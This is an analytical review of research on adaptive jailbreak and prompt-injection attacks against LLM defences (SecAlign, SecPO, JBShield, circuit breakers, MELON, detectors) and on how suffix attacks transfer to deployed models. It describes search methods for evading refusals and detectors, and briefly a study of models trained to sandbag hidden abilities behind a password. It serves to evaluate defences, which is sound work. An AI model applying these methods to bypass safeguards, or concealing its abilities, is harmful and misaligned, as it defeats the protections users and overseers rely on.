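In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or reruns the attack with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks to re-test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

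| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model's internal states | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect malicious inputs | Above 90% |
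| PIGuard | Detects malicious inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Nasr and colleagues bypassed the remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, in every case they tested. Each test followed the setup in the defence's original paper, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

Fixed collections of old attacks had made some of these defences look far better than they were. Meta-SecAlign, for example, let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. The MELON result suggests that much of the problem was that earlier tests searched too weakly for attacks, since an attack that knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that did.

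The attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score to measure their progress. A company can hide that score, but more than 500 participants in a related competition found many attacks with limited feedback. Together, they succeeded on every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

These results are better evidence about whether attacks exist than about greedy search. Most of the automated attacks used a language model to propose and rewrite whole passages, so a defence could have failed against them even if it had removed the structure that token swapping needs. Gradient-based search reached 96% against RPO, close to the 98% from reinforcement learning, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable in general. A defence that stops GCG may therefore still fail against more reliable attacks.

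### Training against prompt injection

SecAlign, a predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, marks which part of the input is data and trains the model to ignore instructions found there. In its original tests, GCG succeeded almost 0% of the time. Pandya and colleagues, who had found that gradients added little to token swapping on such models, retested SecAlign on 40 examples with GCG and an attack of their own.

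| SecAlign model | Tokens the attacker may choose | GCG | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

Even ordinary GCG did much better than in the original tests. Part of the difference may come from the text each search started with. Pandya and colleagues recommend starting from random text instead of a fixed string, because the starting point strongly affects the result.

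Their new attack also swaps one token at a time, but it first uses a score based on the model's attention and later switches to the probability of the target text. On Mistral with 20 tokens, it succeeded on 30 examples, compared with 13 for GCG. Greedy swapping could therefore still break SecAlign, but GCG's usual score was a poor guide to which swaps would work. On Llama with 20 tokens, the difference is only three examples and could be chance.

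Adding more tokens helped both attacks. But the extra tokens went before the injected instruction and the original 20 came after it, so the position of the extra tokens may have mattered as well as their number.

A better search algorithm can also succeed without a new kind of score. The agents in *Claudini* mostly combined and adjusted existing techniques, developing their algorithms on three unrelated models with random token strings as targets. The best of these algorithms then succeeded on all 50 examples against Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method. An older algorithm's low success rate can therefore result from weaknesses in the algorithm as much as from the defence.

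Adversarial training addresses this problem by searching for new attacks while the model trains. Nasr and colleagues note that, in research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection, while training on freshly optimised ones gave some. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to prompt injection. One language model proposes injected instructions, the target model responds, and a judge scores the result. The target then trains on the strongest attack found in up to 240 attempts per example.

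They also changed the training objective. Meta-SecAlign's objective discourages the model from moving too far from its undefended version, which preserves its usefulness. On an input that contains an injection, however, the undefended version may obey the attacker, so staying close to it works against security. Chen and colleagues instead compare the model with an ideal one that behaves as if the injection were absent:

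$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The trainers can compute the ideal model's outputs without building it, by running the undefended model on the clean input from which they made the injected one. For each example, the new objective pushes the weights in the same direction as the old one, but it pushes harder on examples where the injection had most changed the undefended model's preferences.

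Chen and colleagues tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools to complete tasks. With 800 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against this model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

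This is a large improvement, but in the main tests attackers could not see the weights. Chen and colleagues report better resistance to GCG, but the strongest white-box searches are a harder test, and the agents' algorithms had broken Meta-SecAlign completely. Because attackers were limited to 800 attempts, we also can't tell whether the defence removed the remaining attacks or made them rarer. If success kept rising steadily with more attempts, rarer attacks would be the better explanation. Resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks either, since an injected instruction can be one that the model would not normally refuse.

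### Detectors that read internal states

JBShield uses the model's internal state to measure how toxic a prompt appears and how much it resembles known jailbreaks, and flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both measurements are high. Its developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for a version of GCG modified to evade JBShield.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried three other objectives on the same model. They counted an attack as successful if it produced harmful output without being flagged.

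| Aim of the search | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Weaken refusal | 6.1% |
| Evade the detector | 50.0% |
| Do both | 53.4% |

JBShield flagged nearly every suffix that only weakened refusal. Attacks aimed at the detector itself worked much better, because JBShield flags a prompt only when both readings are high, and the attacker has to lower only one. The search still swapped tokens in the same way as GCG, so the original 0% seems to have come from a poorly chosen attack objective.

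Combining the two aims may not have helped at all. The percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. The combined attack produced 88 suffixes for 100 requests, so its 53.4% success rate represents 47 successes. The best attack on the detector alone also had 47 successes, which is 50.0% of the 94 suffixes it produced. When JBShield was also set to adjust the model's internal state after detecting a problem, the combined attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

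Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with a refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. The readings from ordinary harmless prompts form one cluster, and those from ordinary harmful prompts form another. The detector flags a prompt if its readings lie far from both clusters. At a threshold that flags about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 attacks built to beat JBShield.

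An adaptive attack on the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search rounds as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker has conflicting aims, because weakening refusal moves the state away from the readings that harmless prompts produce. The conflict is not obvious, since models don't normally refuse harmless prompts.

The printed objective also has a problem. It is meant to move the readings towards the harmless cluster, but the search minimises a term proportional to

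$$\frac{1}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from that cluster. This term shrinks as $d$ grows, so the formula rewards moving away. In a small trial of different weights for the term, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if it pointed the wrong way. If the code matches the formula, the 7% may mostly reflect a misdirected attack. If the formula is a misprint, the result still comes from a search with a limit of 600 rounds, which most runs used up.

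The detector was also weaker on fluent jailbreaks. It caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request, and 72% of prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. All the experiments used one model.

### Training that changes internal states

Circuit breakers go further by retraining the model to disrupt internal states that lead to harmful output. This seems to alter the model's structure. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a related use of the technique on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In a locked model without circuit-breaker training, a fixed edit to the internal state recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered none of it and made performance slightly worse. The edit relied on a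 simple linear difference between the locked and unlocked states, which the training had broken.

Circuit breakers removed one kind of simple structure, but attacks still work on models that have them. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work by Schwinn and Geisler that broke both publicly released models every time. That attack needs the weights because it changes the input embeddings directly, and it can use vectors that don't correspond to any token. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a suffix made of real tokens would work. Nasr and colleagues, however, reported a 100% success rate with an attack that used real text.

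During latent adversarial training, a search keeps looking for small changes to the model's internal state that bring out harmful behaviour, and the model learns to behave safely despite them. These changes need not match any real text, so the training can cover weaknesses that no token search has found. But the trainers have to limit the size of the changes, and a suffix may move the state beyond that limit. Even if GCG did worse against such a model, a stronger suffix might still succeed.

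Training that reaches beyond the first few tokens of the reply instead targets the attack's assumption that a model which starts to comply will continue. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. GCG became much less successful but still sometimes worked. After this kind of training, the search can produce a compliant opening and still get no harmful answer, because the model can return to refusing. GCG's usual loss scores only the opening, so it becomes a poor guide to whether the attack will succeed, and an attacker would need a score that covers more of the reply. Researchers would have to rerun the search with such a score to find out whether deeper training also removes the structure that greedy search needs.

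### Closed and deployed models

Outsiders can't run GCG on leading closed models, but they can try suffixes found on open ones. Li and Liu sent such suffixes to four models through chat services and compared the suffixes with a short affirmative opener used alone.

| Model | Li and Liu's suffixes | Opener alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.5% | 0.8% |
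| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Only the last of these is a closed model, and there the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.17$). The suffixes had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they were built for other models. The result doesn't show that no suffix works against Claude, or that a greedy search with access to Claude's weights would fail. It also doesn't test attackers who adjust an attack after seeing Claude's replies.

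Transfer can also fail between open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best of Li and Liu's transferred suffixes succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the opener alone, but two others succeeded just 13.1% and 16.3% of the time. A poor result for one transferred suffix therefore doesn't rule out a better result for another.

Keeping the logits secret gives closed models some protection by itself, because it makes the search less effective, though it doesn't change how the model responds to any suffix. Li and Liu simulated a service that reveals scores for only the 20 most likely next tokens. On three small open models, the search's first token matched its full-access choice on at most 18% of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 42.5% to 36.5% when the search could see only those 20 scores, and to 24.5% when it also had to choose its tokens from among those 20.

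For deployed systems, black-box tests are more informative than transferred suffixes, because the attacker can respond to the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since overtaken by newer models, was about as secure on AgentDojo as their own defended model, even when the attacker had 800 attempts per task. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had broken the combination of Google's Model Armor and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 90% of the time. The two tests used different setups, so their results can't be used to compare the companies or measure progress over time.

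The GPT-5.5 result covers everything OpenAI uses to protect the model, including proprietary defences that outsiders can't test separately. It is good evidence that a deployed system can resist a strong black-box search for prompt injections, but it can't show whether OpenAI's training removed the structure that greedy search exploits or whether other safeguards stopped attacks that would have worked on the model alone. To find out, someone with the weights would have to run a fresh search on the model without those safeguards, then repeat it with them in place.
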